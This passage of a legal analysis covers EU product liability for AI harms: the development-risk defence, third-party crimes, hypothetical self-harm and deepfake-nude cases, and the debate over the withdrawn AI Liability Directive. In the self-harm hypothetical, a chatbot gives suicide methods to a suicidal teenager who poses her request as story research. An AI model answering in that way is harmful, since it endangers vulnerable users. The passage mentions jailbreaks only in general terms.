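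The blood authority relied on this defence in 2001 and lost, because scientists already knew that blood could carry the virus, even if they could not find it in a particular bag. Developers likewise know that some jailbreaks will succeed. To use the defence after a jailbreak that nobody had seen before, a developer would have to persuade the court that the defect was the model's weakness to that one technique, not to jailbreaks in general.

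Member states may drop the defence under certain conditions. Finland's draft omits it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A developer could therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany for the same answer.

### When someone else commits the crime

European law differs most from American law in how it treats another person's crime. Under Article 13, if a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation. In *Benavides*, Tesla owed only about a third of the compensatory damages. Under the directive, a manufacturer in its position would owe all of them and would have to pursue the driver for his share.

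The rule applies only after the victim has proved a defect that contributed to her injury. A developer sued over a shooting would therefore concentrate on recital 46, arguing that the public can't expect a product to be safe when a murderer uses it. If that argument fails, the developer can't avoid liability merely by calling the murder a superseding cause.

The victim's own fault can still reduce or eliminate compensation. A developer could argue this against a suicidal user's family, but usually not against a passer-by whom a user shot. Article 15 prevents the developer from limiting its liability to either through its terms of use.

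### A self-harm case

Suppose a fifteen-year-old girl in Munich spends weeks telling a chatbot released in 2027 that she wants to die. She then says she is writing a story and asks about suicide methods. The chatbot answers, she uses one of the methods, and her parents sue under Germany's new law.

The parents do not have to prove that the company was careless or propose a safer design. The public is surely entitled to expect that a chatbot open to teenagers will not give suicide methods to a girl who has said she wants to die. It is foreseeable that a child would use a cover story like hers. The court can order the company to disclose its logs and classifier settings. The development-risk defence looks hopeless, since developers have tested for this danger for years. The parents' main difficulty is proving causation, as it would be in America. The company may also blame the girl, though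 German judges would take her age into account.

The parents would probably have a better chance of winning than in most American states, but they would receive far less money. The directive covers material losses such as funeral expenses and leaves compensation for grief to national law. German courts have typically awarded close relatives around €10,000 for bereavement, and Germany does not have punitive damages. A developer that compared the cost of a safeguard with the damages it expected to pay would have much less reason to add the safeguard in Germany than in California.

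### A sexual-image case

Suppose a stranger uses an AI image tool to turn a woman's photograph into a fake nude, then posts the result. She lives in Amsterdam and sues the tool's developer.

Her first problem is the kind of harm she has suffered. Article 6 covers death, physical injury, medically recognised damage to psychological health, and some damage to property and data. Under recital 24, an invasion of privacy is not enough by itself. She can claim if the images cause a depression that a doctor certifies and that affects her general health, but not if they only leave her humiliated and angry. Covington notes that the Dutch draft does not expressly require medical recognition. Dutch courts may have to read that requirement into the draft, because the directive generally forbids member states to give victims more protection than the directive provides.

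If she succeeds on that point, much of the rest is easier. The tool itself made the image, so a refusal would have prevented it, and the stranger's conduct does not reduce the developer's liability. The developer would argue that the stranger's use was unlawful and therefore not reasonably foreseeable. That argument is weaker if the developer promoted its tool for sexual images, as xAI did with Grok's "spicy mode", because courts must consider how a manufacturer presents its product. The 2026 deal on the AI Act also included a ban on AI "nudification". If the ban covers this tool, she can argue that the tool lacked the safety EU law requires.

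She may do better under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which the directive leaves untouched. It allows compensation for non-material harm, and the Court of Justice held in *UI v Österreichische Post* (2023) that the harm need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. She would have to show that the developer, not only the stranger, was responsible for unlawfully processing her photograph. In America, Doe and St. Clair are testing whether product law can cover this kind of harm, but in Europe the directive largely rules that out unless the victim becomes ill.

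### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

For harms outside the directive, victims mostly depend on national laws that require proof of fault. The AI Liability Directive would have made these claims easier by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused its AI system's output. Stanciuc reports that the European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

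Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about whether to revive it. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's home, for which people hold the manufacturer liable. The revised Product Liability Directive already treats a chatbot much like a charger when somebody is injured, so the comparison is a weaker argument than it sounds. The gaps in the law concern discrimination, purely financial losses, invasions of privacy that data protection law does not reach, and models not yet on sale. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, writes that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate over who is responsible for harm during testing. Van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing and development.

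Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the Act mainly lets regulators investigate and fine companies, and gives an injured person no right to compensation.
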